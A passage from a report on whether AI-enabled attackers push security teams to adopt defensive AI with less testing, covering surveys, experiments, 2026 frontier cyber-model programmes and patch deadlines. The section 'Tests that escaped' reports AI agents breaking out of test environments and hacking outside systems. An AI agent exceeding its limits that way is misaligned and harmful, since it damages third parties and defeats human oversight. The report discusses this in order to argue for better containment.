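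Adoption was still limited a year later. In October 2026 the threat intelligence company Flashpoint reported that 25% of security teams were using agents in active defence and 20% were running closed pilots. Another 35% were considering adoption within one to two years, and 20% had no plans (Palmer, 2026, *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*). One respondent told Flashpoint that a "confidently wrong" agent is worse than a slow one.

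More security leaders approve of using AI agents than have deployed them. In Strike48's *Agentic Security Survey* (2026), 84% of 100 security leaders agreed that agents should do first-line work such as sorting alerts, while 36% already had agents in production for at least one task, a gap of 48 points. Strike48, which sells an agent platform, reports a gap of 62 points between agreement and deployment. It counts only the 22% who were ready to automate first-line work fully, which is a much stricter test than having deployed an agent.

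Security leaders mostly hold back because they doubt that agents are reliable. In the Strike48 survey, 52% did not trust the output enough to let agents act alone, and 71% worried that an agent might do something unintended or harmful. In a survey of 3,934 business and technology leaders by the consulting firm PwC, 55% ranked reliability among the obstacles to wider use of agents (Muncaster, 2026, *AI Threats Top Cybersecurity Preparedness Gap, PwC Finds*). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the lack of quality-assurance methods among the barriers that defenders face. More time for testing will not help a firm much if it has no good way to check whether a tool is safe.

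Axios' *AI cyber threats give security leaders decision fatigue* describes companies in August 2026 that had new budgets for AI threats but were still debating where to spend them. Delay is hardest to justify when a firm isn't using the time to test, because it loses money each day and learns little about the tool. At the moderate threat in the earlier table ($50,000 a day), a 180-day debate would cost $9 million and leave the tool untested. Deploying it untested on the first day would have an expected cost of $5 million.

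This argument holds only if the tool prevents losses on that scale, and none of these surveys compared break-ins at firms with and without agents. Most of the people who urge haste also sell security products. Vendors don't all agree, however. Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, told Axios that no "AI easy button" exists and that companies can start with fundamentals such as detecting threats and fixing known weaknesses.

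Low adoption figures can also reflect careful vetting. The 20% of teams in Flashpoint's survey with closed pilots have not adopted agents, but they are testing them, as a cautious buyer should. Strike48's respondents also wanted tests, saying that proof that a platform works, including on their own data, was most likely to make them seriously evaluate it.

### Whether the surveys conflict

Surveys differ in what they count as using AI, which explains most of the apparent conflict between the finding that 78% of organisations use it and the finding that the industry is slow to adopt it.

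| Survey | Respondents | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bromiley, 2026 | 536 practitioners | AI in the security strategy | 78% |
| World Economic Forum, autumn 2025 | 804 executives and experts | Any AI-enabled security tool | 77% |
| Splunk, summer 2025 | 650 security chiefs | Generative AI in security work | 40% |
| Strike48, 2026 | 100 security leaders | Agents in production for at least one task | 36% |
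| Palmer, October 2026 | Security teams | Agents in active defence | 25% |
| Splunk, summer 2025 | 650 security chiefs | Agents (probably full deployment) | 6% |
| Bromiley, 2026 | 536 practitioners | AI with very little oversight | about 5% |

The more freedom the AI has, the fewer organisations use it. This is roughly what we would expect if organisations followed the NCSC's advice to judge automation by its reach and reversibility, although the surveys differ too much in date and respondents for a precise comparison. Some differences between surveys may come from who answered. About 80% of the SANS practitioners said that their organisation uses generative AI for security tasks, twice the share among Splunk's security chiefs a year earlier. Use grew during that year, but security chiefs may also be unaware of the half of that use that no policy covers.

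Hasty and slow adoption can occur in the same firm. Its analysts may paste logs into an unvetted chatbot while a committee spends a year discussing whether to buy an agent. A general reluctance to deploy agents is also weak evidence about the minority that has deployed them. If pressure from attackers leads to less testing, the effect will probably appear first among these early adopters, but none of the surveys reports how they tested their agents before deployment.

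### What the surveys have not measured

Surveys provide reasonable evidence that defenders feel pressure. Splunk found that security chiefs feel more of it as attackers use more AI, according to Channel Dive. Splunk also attributes the pressure to boards that mandate AI across the whole business. Of the 57 leaders in the SANS survey, 63% had shifted their priorities towards using AI for defence over the past year. Splunk also found that the share of security chiefs who worry about their own liability for security incidents rose from 56% to 78% in a year. That worry could lead them to deploy AI sooner or to test it more, since an AI agent that shuts down a hospital's servers also causes a security incident.

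No public survey appears to have measured how long or how thoroughly organisations tested their defensive tools before and after a rise in the threat. The closest trend data are on patching speed. Adaptiva's *State of Patch Management Report 2026* (2026), a vendor's survey of more than 200 IT and security professionals, shows that most organisations now install patches within six days, much faster than in previous years. They may have sped up by testing less, automating their tests, or reviewing patches sooner.

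In a useful survey, firms would answer questions about one tool at a time. They would report how many days it ran on their own data, whether it ran alongside the old system before it was allowed to act, how many machines the first release covered, and which planned testing steps they dropped and why. The same firms would answer the same questions every year, including, for comparison, some that face little threat from AI-enabled attackers.

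In the SANS survey, 45% of practitioners reported a confirmed AI-enabled attack in the past year and 33% a suspected one. The same people said how they validate their AI, but Bromiley does not compare the two sets of answers. SANS could use them to check whether teams with a confirmed attack were less likely to run their AI in parallel with older systems. If so, that would be a first sign that attacks lead to less testing. It would be weak evidence, though, because teams that check their systems poorly may also be easier to attack.

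## Experiments on urgency and on defensive AI tools

Surveys cannot show that attackers cause firms to test less, because firms under heavy attack differ from other firms in many ways. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning the information participants receive. The experiments closest to this report's question are about public support for new weapons, software work under deadlines, and analysts working with an AI tool.

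### Rivals and the appeal of new weapons

Most experiments on threat concern autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Horowitz, 2016) discusses an experiment in which people read different reasons for having such weapons. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. According to *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), competition from other countries and the protection of soldiers both increased support.

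*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) gives figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Support was 61% for weapons that protect US soldiers and work better than the alternatives, and 41% for offensive weapons that work no better. Because these descriptions differ in both purpose and performance, the 20-point gap does not show the effect of need alone. Horowitz also used a convenience sample and told no participants that the weapons worked worse than existing ones, which matters here because an undertested weapon may well work worse.

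*AI on the Battlefield?*, a newer experiment with 2,500 Americans, found that support for lethal autonomous weapons rises when people learn that rivals are developing them. Support also rises when people learn that allies are developing them, so fear of an enemy cannot be the whole explanation. Some people may take other countries' interest as a sign that the weapons work.

Other experiments found that who the opponent was had no effect. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues told people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that the enemy was either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Support for using autonomous weapons did not differ significantly between the two. Lushenko showed senior officers at two US war colleges nine randomly varied descriptions of a military AI system. Their trust was about the same whether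 China, Russia or a friendly country also had the system. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise, and it fell to 0.47 when the system caused the most civilian deaths. But every description was set in a large war against a peer adversary, so the experiment did not vary how serious the threat was.

*Algorithmic Aversion?*, an experiment with 999 Americans, found that support for autonomous weapons also depends on how error-prone they seem compared with human-operated weapons. So wanting a weapon because a rival has one doesn't mean accepting it untested.

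In a Gallup poll, 39% of Americans supported developing autonomous AI weapons, but 53% would if other countries developed them first (Vigers and Lall, *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*). The sample was 3,128 adults, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Gallup seems to have asked the same people both questions, so the second may have prompted some of them to change their answer. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, from the same research project, reports that 80% would keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, and that 72% want independent experts to test AI systems. In addition, 87% think it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments will attack the US with AI within two decades. If the same people answered the questions about rules and attacks, at least two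 thirds must think such an attack at least somewhat likely and still want to keep the rules.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries. Respondents who saw more risk in AI supported military AI more, contrary to the researchers' expectation. The researchers suggest that some respondents see military AI as a strategic necessity. The finding is a correlation, and the survey did not ask about testing.

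One experiment did let people trade safety for speed. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of online players act as companies in a technology race. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The player in front at the end won a prize, but a winner who had made unsafe choices could lose everything. The chance of losing everything grew with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum set at 10%, 60% or 90%.

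Players did not make significantly fewer unsafe choices when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, contrary to the hypothesis that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered. They then looked for other patterns in the decisions of 338 players. They estimated that when two players were level and one had just played safe, that player's odds of making an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just made one. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker, because the effect of race position was statistically significant in only one of the two versions of the full analysis. Like the race models, the game has a rival but no attacker, so it fits security vendors better than their customers.

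### Checking under time pressure

A growing threat may also reduce testing by leaving less time for it. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019) reviews experiments on this, including one by Mäntylä and Itkonen in which people tested software by hand. Their testing was less effective but more efficient under time pressure, which in this kind of test means they found fewer faults in total but more per hour.

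The gain in efficiency could arise even if people work no better in a hurry, because testers tend to find the easiest faults first, so any test that stops early will have a high hourly rate. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a tester finds six faults in the first four hours and four more in the next six. Stopping after four hours raises the rate from 1 to 1.5 faults an hour, which a manager who judges testers by that rate would see as an improvement, even though it leaves four more faults in the product.

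The review also covers an experiment by Fehrenbacher and Smith on choosing software to buy, which is closer to the security chief's decision. People under time pressure concentrated on high-level topics, while those with more time focused more on details. For a security tool, such a detail might be whether it can disconnect the payroll server. But the people who searched best for information were under time pressure and had to explain their choice in writing. A firm in a hurry could easily copy this by asking the security chief to write down the reasons for a purchase and for dropping any test.

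Time pressure doesn't always make decisions worse. In another experiment in the review, people under high time pressure were less willing to continue a troubled software project. A deadline might likewise help a firm abandon a bad security tool sooner.

Haste matters even more if the people who supervise a tool trust it too readily. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice, among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had either ten or seven seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The visibility of the aircraft varied too, so the study cannot isolate the effect of time pressure.

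The experiment does show how people respond to information about testing, because the instructions described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still undergoing tests. Across the full sample, people were more likely to change their answer on the advice of a tested adviser. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 702 of these participants, all aged 25 or under with some university education, with 236 cadets at the US military academy West Point. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a tested adviser as for one still being tested, while the young civilians changed theirs almost equally often for both.

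The civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9% of the trials analysed, compared with 3.9% for the cadets. Kahn and colleagues think that the cadets' training may explain this, but the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, about what guessing would give. The difference in following wrong advice remained after adjusting for practice scores. Both groups rejected correct AI advice much more often than they followed wrong advice, in about 45% of trials.

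Given these results, it is risky to release a tool early with a warning that testing is unfinished, because the warning may change how trained staff use the tool but have little effect on everyone else.

### Trials of AI tools for defenders

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested an AI agent that sorts emails that staff have reported as suspicious. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent. In total, 167 outside security analysts each judged 25 emails. One group worked without AI. A second group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it flagged as malicious at the front of the queue. A third group got the emails in the same order but did not know that an AI had arranged them.

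The agent let analysts find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, assuming that it closes every email it judges harmless and analysts read only the rest. The time saved by not reading the closed emails accounts for 83% of the gain. The gain falls to 3.1 times if a fifth of the emails are malicious, the agent catches 80% of those, and 80% of the emails it flags are malicious.

Because the agent made no mistakes on the trial's emails, Bono planted some by changing its verdicts. The results differed sharply by type of mistake:

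| Planted mistake | Analysts who saw the verdict got it wrong | Analysts without AI got it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious email marked harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless email marked malicious | 54% | 48% |

The gap in the second row could easily be due to chance, so there is no clear sign that analysts blindly accepted the agent's alarms. But they were much too willing to trust the agent when it labeled an email safe.

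Bono's figures support having analysts check a random sample of the emails the agent has cleared, without seeing its verdicts. Bono instead concludes that analysts needn't look at cleared emails, since they would mostly agree with the agent anyway. But if the agent misses 20 of every 100 malicious emails, analysts who see its verdicts would catch about 11 of those 20, and analysts who don't would catch about 17. If nobody looks, all 20 get through. Checking a sample would take little time and would also measure recall, which only a quarter of the teams in the SANS survey track.

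Bono also writes that the productivity gains did not reduce protection, but the trial is too small to show this. With an agent that catches 80% of malicious emails, analysts and agent together caught 70%, compared with 79% for analysts alone. Adjusting for the analysts' experience reduced the estimated loss to four percentage points. This could be chance, but the results are also compatible with a loss of more than ten points. Bono had set out to test whether the share caught would stay within about three points of what analysts caught alone.

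The agent's perfect score shows how a small test can mislead. The emails came from a set of 93, of which 11 were malicious, and the agent judged all 93 correctly. On larger samples, Microsoft measured its accuracy at about 80%. A tool that misses one malicious email in five has about a one in twelve chance of catching all 11. To bring that chance below 1%, a buyer would need 21 malicious emails, or about 180 reported emails if the same share were malicious. Bono notes that large companies can receive hundreds or thousands of such reports a week, so a test of that size would take them days rather than months, though experts would still have to determine the right answer for each email.

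*Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) reports similar benefits for a different job, managing the rules on who may log in to a company's systems and under what conditions. Administrators with the agent were 43% faster and 48% more accurate on average. Accuracy improved most, by more than 200%, in finding missing basic protections. If the results carry over to a firm's own network, the firm gives up these benefits while it delays such a tool.

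Trials like Bono's leave out some of the worst risks. The analysts worked on copies of emails, so no mistake could lock out a user or shut down a server. The trial also doesn't measure how often an agent's repairs break other software. It doesn't show how the agent would handle emails an attacker wrote to mislead it either, so buyers have to test that separately.

### The missing experiment

These studies make parts of the argument plausible. News of a rival's weapons can make people want the same weapons more, time pressure can make testers find fewer faults, and a short trial can miss serious weaknesses in a defensive tool. But none of the studies varied the threat from attackers and measured how much vetting an organisation did.

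Researchers could do this by asking security chiefs to judge hypothetical purchases. Two existing studies use parts of this method. In *Cyberattacks, cyber threats, and attitudes toward cybersecurity policies*, Snider, Shandler and colleagues exposed 1,022 Israelis to simulated cyberattacks and measured their support for security policies. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,000 American and British managers for an experiment on AI adoption.

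Each security chief would read about a firm, a defensive AI tool and some recent news, and would then write a test plan. The plan would state the length of each test, the size of the first release and what the tool may do without approval. Everyone would see the same fault risk, failure cost and testing speed as in the earlier example (10%, $50 million and k = 0.1 a day). The news would vary at random:

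| News | Daily loss the tool would prevent | Best test length |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | $50,000 | 23 days |
| More attacks, without AI | $50,000 | 23 days |
| More attacks, with AI | $50,000 | 23 days |
| More attacks with AI, which the tool would stop | $250,000 | 7 days |
| Competitors have bought the tool | $50,000 | 23 days |

Holding the daily loss at $50,000 helps show whether security chiefs shorten tests because of pressure or good judgement. If they plan shorter tests in response to AI attacks that the tool cannot stop, they are cutting tests for no good reason. If attacks without AI have the same effect, AI is not the cause. The row on competitors would show whether chiefs respond to other buyers rather than to attackers. If the tool would stop the new attacks, shortening tests would be a mistake only if chiefs cut them to well below seven days.

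If test lengths typically varied by about 15 days between respondents, detecting a five-day difference between two kinds of news would require about 140 security chiefs for each kind, or 700 for all five kinds, slightly more than the 650 Splunk surveyed. Fewer chiefs would be needed if each judged several purchases, as the officers in Lushenko's study judged several AI systems.

Security chiefs would probably promise more testing than they do in practice, because they don't have to run hypothetical tests. The comparison would still be informative if they exaggerated by the same amount regardless of which news they read. A follow-up could use real purchases. An industry body that warns its members about attacks could send them all the same technical details but tell only a random half that the attackers used AI. It could then compare how long members in each half tested the next security tool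 they bought.

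## How AI labs, banks and agencies responded to stronger AI hackers in 2026

In the spring of 2026, AI became much better at hacking, and almost everyone who defends a large network heard about it within weeks. This is the closest thing to an experiment on whether AI-enabled attackers push defenders to test their own AI less. However, it has no unaffected group for comparison, and nobody measured how long defenders had tested their tools before. But companies and officials published whom they checked before handing over the new models, and how fast they wanted others to act.

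### A head start for defenders

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find previously unknown ("zero-day") flaws in software and write code to exploit them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model had already found thousands of these flaws, and its hacking ability came from its skill at understanding and modifying complex software. That skill also makes the model useful for fixing flaws.

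Anthropic held the model back from the public. It gave access through Project Glasswing to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

This is an example of differential access, giving defenders a capability before attackers can get it. *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025) argued for this a year earlier and described three approaches: promoting access, managing it, and denying it by default. Under all three, defenders should have priority so that they can prepare for attackers who later obtain a similar capability. Defenders who search first can remove flaws that attackers would otherwise find, because attackers can't exploit a flaw once everyone has installed the patch.

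How much this helps depends on how many repairs defenders finish during the head start. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren noted that Anthropic had announced plans to release "Mythos-class" models to customers within weeks. That announcement came on 28 May, 51 days after the launch. In 2025, organisations took a median of 43 days to fully fix flaws that attackers were known to be using, according to Verizon figures quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. The head start was therefore little longer than the typical time to fix one known flaw, not counting the time needed to discover it and write the patch. Safeguards in the released models could extend the head start, but it could end early if a rival released a similar model. Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar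 capabilities within 18 months.

Differential access can also make defence harder for everyone outside the programme. Each repair produces a patch that attackers can study, and Google discovered agents doing this. A company without access to Mythos has more patches to install and less time to install them.

### Whom Anthropic checked

Anthropic chose the participants, evaluated the model, and published its methods and results. In its description of the project, Anthropic doesn't mention testing the model in participants' own environments, so any such testing was up to the participants.

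Whether this matters depends on what the participant does with the model. By the NCSC's five criteria, a bank takes little risk if it lets Mythos read a copy of its source code, but a lot if it lets Mythos test attacks on its live payment system or install patches there that the model wrote.

A vendor's decision to give a buyer access to a model is weak evidence that the buyer is ready to use it. The decision shows that the vendor trusts the buyer not to misuse the model, but gives little indication of whether the buyer has tried it on old systems, limited its permissions or rehearsed switching it off. *Asymmetry by Design* includes a defender's maturity among the factors that developers should consider, but even a mature security team can be surprised by how a new tool behaves on its network.

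### What officials told the banks

On 7 April the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, met the heads of large banks at the Treasury on short notice. The heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs were among those invited, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Regulators class all the invited banks as important to the stability of the financial system.

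Accounts of the meeting differ. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said publicly that Bessent and Powell "went through the cyber risks" to make sure the bankers knew about them, as Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports. Unnamed people told reporters that officials also urged the banks to use Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems. They said officials had mentioned no specific threat to financial institutions, according to Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026).

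If the unnamed sources are right, officials who oversee the banks recommended Mythos in the week it came out because of what attackers might do with similar tools. That would be a clear case of AI-enabled attackers pushing defenders to adopt AI. Banks also moved fast. By 13 April, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were all testing the model internally, according to Insurance Journal's sources. "Testing" could mean that they were evaluating Mythos itself or already using it to look for flaws. A bank could have done both at once without being careless if it worked on isolated copies of its systems.

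Nobody has reported that officials asked the banks how they would vet the model. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026) quotes Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, as saying that such models had no governance framework and needed one.

Bank examiners, who inspect banks for the regulators, are probably the outsiders best placed to ask how a bank tested a new tool. In her letter to Bessent, Warren argues that the government was weakening them just as the threat grew. It had cut their numbers, and a proposed rule would let them act on a cybersecurity problem only if it was likely, rather than merely possible, to cause the bank serious financial harm. Warren is a political opponent of the administration, and her letter is about attacks rather than undertested defences. But the proposed standard would be hard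 to apply to a new AI tool, because nobody yet knows how likely the tool is to fail.

### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI had run its own restricted programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, since February. On 14 April it announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, along with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI argued that the risk depends on who is using a model and with what level of access, as well as on the model itself. OpenAI did not think it practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", so it wanted to replace case-by-case decisions with automated identity checks and other signals of trust.

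In May, OpenAI added GPT-5.5-Cyber, bringing its levels of access to three. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) illustrates them with a published software flaw. At the default level, the model will not write an exploit. For a verified defender, it writes one to check that a patch works. GPT-5.5-Cyber will also run the exploit against a live target, which OpenAI allows only for authorised work.

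The checks become stricter at each level of access, but most of them concern the user. OpenAI verifies identities, watches for misuse and limits what each customer may use the model for. From June, individuals with the most permissive access had to protect their accounts against phishing, while organisations could instead attest that they had such protection. These checks make it less likely that a criminal gets the model, but they would not reveal that an approved hospital was about to run an exploit on a server that crashes easily.

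OpenAI recommended the ordinary GPT-5.5 with verified access for most security work, and said that GPT-5.5-Cyber, its most permissive model, was not meant to be much more capable. Among its partners, the security company Snyk called the partnership "a strategic necessity" because attackers were already using such models, while Anthony Grieco of Cisco said that "speed cannot be traded for trust".

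Both companies thus checked users and models, but left customers to check the setting where they would use the tool. As access widens, the customer's own testing matters more. The first participants in Glasswing included some of the world's largest software companies, which have staff who can design a trial. A regional hospital that buys a similar model six months later may have no such staff, even if it passes an automated identity check.

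### Shorter deadlines for patches

Organisations without access to the new models felt the pressure mainly through patches. In the spring, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a coming "patch wave". According to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned that skilled people using AI were making attackers more likely to find and exploit flaws on a large scale.

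Officials had better data on how quickly defenders fixed flaws than on how quickly attackers could exploit them. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) warned that the new models could "reportedly" cut the time needed to find a flaw and build an exploit from months to hours. *BOD 26-04* (2026), an order from CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, states that AI "may further narrow" the time between a patch and an attack. According to Verizon, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before. If attackers need hours and defenders need 43 days, systems would remain exposed for a long time even if the estimate for attackers were far off.

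India's national cyber response team, CERT-In, set the shortest deadlines. In a blueprint dated 25 May 2026, CERT-In (2026) expects organisations to immediately contain a known exploited flaw in internet-facing and especially valuable systems, and to patch it, mitigate it or remove the exposure within 12 hours "where feasible". It allows one to five days for other serious flaws. These deadlines are indicative rather than binding (Infosecurity Magazine, *India's CERT-In Sets 12-Hour Patch Deadline for Exposed Flaws*).

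CISA's order of 10 June is binding on civilian federal agencies. Agencies have to ask four questions about each flaw: whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and whether it would give them total or only partial control. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), by a company that sells tools for managing such flaws, explains how the answers translate into deadlines:

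| Deadline | Example of a flaw in this group |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a search for signs of a break-in | Attackers already use it, and it gives them total control |
| 3 days | No known attacks, but the system is exposed and an automated attack would give total control |
| 14 days | Attackers already use it, but it gives only partial control of an internal system |
| 60 days | No known attacks, and an automated attack would give partial control of an internal system |
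| Next system upgrade | None of the four risk factors applies |

The previous order gave agencies 14 days to fix newer flaws on the list, whatever the system. Three days is much shorter, and in the most urgent group, agencies must also use part of that time to check whether somebody has already broken in.

CISA's order also affected the agencies' suppliers. Because of it, FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that certifies cloud services for government use, moved its planned date for making similar rules compulsory from June 2027 to 7 December 2026. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called CISA's timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and warned that companies might mistake them for a schedule every organisation should follow.

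### What the deadlines leave of testing

None of these authorities told anyone to stop testing patches, but most said little about testing them before installing them. CERT-In asks for "timely and controlled" repairs, but the checks listed in its chapter on patching, such as rescanning the system and trying to break in, all come after the fix and are meant to confirm that the flaw is gone. They might not show that the patch had broken other software, such as payroll. CISA's (2026) summary of required actions does not include testing the patch either. According to Wiley Rein, CISA treats installing the available patch as the default and asks agencies to contact it if a patch causes severe difficulty.

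The NCSC advises organisations to "update by default", using automatic updates and starting with systems on the edge of the network, according to National Technology News' *NCSC urges organisations to prepare for ‘vulnerability patch wave’*. A firm that does this installs a patch unless somebody has a reason to hold it back, rather than following the usual practice of waiting until somebody has tested and approved it.

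The Australian Signals Directorate (2011) addresses the trade-off between testing patches and installing them quickly most directly, in advice first published long before the current models. It suggests that large organisations might test every patch in a separate environment, while small ones might skip the tests and undo any patch that causes problems. It adds that when attackers are already using a flaw, the protection from patching "far outweighs" the drawback of occasionally having to undo a patch.

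That is convincing for most exploited flaws on exposed systems, where each day of waiting adds serious risk, but less so where a bad patch does lasting damage or rollback fails. Half of the bad patches in Beattie and colleagues' sample came to light only after more than two weeks. Patches may have improved since 2001, but if faults still take anywhere near that long to surface, an organisation that patches within three days can learn little from other people's problems, especially when a hundred agencies share the same deadline.

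Three days is still enough time for a staged rollout. An agency can patch ten machines on the first morning, several hundred on the second day and the rest on the third. This would catch a patch that stops computers from starting, but not one whose faults take longer to appear.

Organisations can also meet many of the deadlines without installing the patch straight away. CERT-In accepts mitigation or removal of the exposure, and FedRAMP lets a cloud provider block the route of attack so that the flaw is no longer reachable from the internet or open to automated attack. In CISA's scheme, taking a system off the public internet can move the flaw into a group with a longer deadline. An organisation can use the extra time to test the patch properly. But the workaround is also a hurried change. A new firewall rule can cut off customers just as a bad patch can, although it is usually easier to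 reverse.

### The case for patching selectively

Rushing to patch every flaw would probably harm testing more than setting a strict deadline for a few, an argument CISA makes under the slogan "patch smarter, not harder". CyberScoop reports that when CISA sorted one large agency's flaws into its new groups, only 1% fell into the three-day group, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

This leaves agencies time to test patches, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an agency has 1,000 unpatched flaws, each with its own patch, and staff who can test 20 patches a day. Testing everything would take 50 working days, so an order to patch everything in two weeks would force the agency to install most patches untested. With CISA's proportions, only ten flaws would need a fix within three days, and staff could test those patches in half a day. Another 600 could wait.

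The benefit disappears if the urgent group grows, which AI could cause by making more attacks automatable. If 10% of the 1,000 flaws were urgent, the same staff could test only 60 of the 100 patches in time. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Chris Butera, a CISA official, is more confident and said agencies should manage three days, which is why CISA did not choose a 24-hour limit, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*.

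Selective patching also depends on knowing which flaws attackers will use. CISA's list records attacks that have already happened, and Wiley Rein notes that CISA's guidance does not cover attacks that begin before a flaw is listed. A patch that an agency has put off for months can become urgent the day CISA lists the flaw. The agency can prepare by testing deferred patches in quiet weeks and keeping them ready to install.

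Some defenders want to rely less on patches. Lionel Litty, the security chief of Menlo Security, told Computer Weekly that organisations should also look at containment, technology that limits what an attacker can do through an unpatched flaw. Menlo sells such products, but the reasoning is sound, because containment reduces the risk of each day spent waiting for a patch to pass its tests.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

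By autumn, AI was finding far more flaws than people were fixing. In November 2026 the security company VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, according to the Infosecurity Magazine article *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that had been reported to the software's maintainers, which means about 4% had been fixed. Even if maintainers had fixed all 217 in one month, fixing the rest at that pace would take nearly two years.

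The ledger may make repair look slower than it is. Maintainers may have received many of the reports only recently, fixed some flaws without anyone updating the entry, or decided that others were not worth fixing. Repair can also be faster when developers run a tool on their own code, because they can fix what it finds at once, while a volunteer who receives reports from a stranger first has to confirm that each flaw is real. OpenAI said in April that Codex Security, which checks code and proposes fixes for a human to review, had contributed to more than 3,000 repairs of serious flaws, but this difference means that count is not comparable to the ledger's.

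The backlog suggests that maintainers have not responded to the pressure by releasing patches without checking them, because more flaws would probably be listed as fixed if they had. Some of the delay may be careful testing, though a shortage of people would produce the same delay. But thousands of known, unrepaired flaws also give firms a reason to let AI write and install patches with less human review, and that review is the step that catches bad repairs.

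The backlog also weakens one common reason for rushing, because finding a flaw prevents no attacks until somebody fixes it. A firm that already has more findings than its engineers can handle in a year would therefore lose little by testing a new AI scanner for another month, so its daily loss from waiting (a in the earlier formula) is small. The scanner might still find a flaw much more dangerous than any in the queue, which is a reason to try it early on the most exposed systems.

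### Tests that escaped

Testing a powerful agent carries risks too. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The owners of those systems bore some of the harm from tests they had not agreed to. In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies.

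A buyer's trial could go wrong in the same way. A firm that runs an agent alongside its old system, and wants the agent only to watch, should withhold the passwords and network connections it would need to act, because an instruction not to act may fail. An agent that can reach the payroll server is already in use, even if the firm still calls it a trial. These incidents are a reason to contain tests better rather than skip them, since an agent that leaves a laboratory's test environment might also exceed its limits in a customer's network, where fewer people are likely to be watching.

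### Which links the events support

The events of 2026 support the first link, that a growing threat creates pressure, better than any survey does. CISA, CERT-In and the NCSC all cited AI as a reason for urgency, and FedRAMP brought a compulsory date forward by almost six months. However, most of the official pressure was to install patches and look for flaws. CERT-In encouraged organisations to use AI agents in security monitoring, but it also asked for controlled automation and tests of AI systems. None of these authorities set a deadline for adopting an AI tool, whereas the Pentagon wants new models in use within 30 days of their release.

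These events only indirectly support the second link, that pressure leads defenders to test less. A three-day deadline leaves less time to test a patch than a 14-day one, but no agency has published which tests, if any, it dropped. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how its customers tried out the restricted models before relying on them. The events provide no evidence for the third and fourth links, because nobody has traced an outage to a test that a bank or agency skipped in this rush, or compared the harm from such an outage with the harm from waiting.

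When CISA's deadlines take full effect on 7 December 2026, each agency will have to install some patches within three days and others within 14, often with the same staff and on similar machines. If agencies record how long they tested each patch and whether they had to undo it, CISA could see whether the three-day patches got less testing and failed more often. It would have to account for other differences, since the three-day patches fix more dangerous flaws and vendors may have written them in a hurry.

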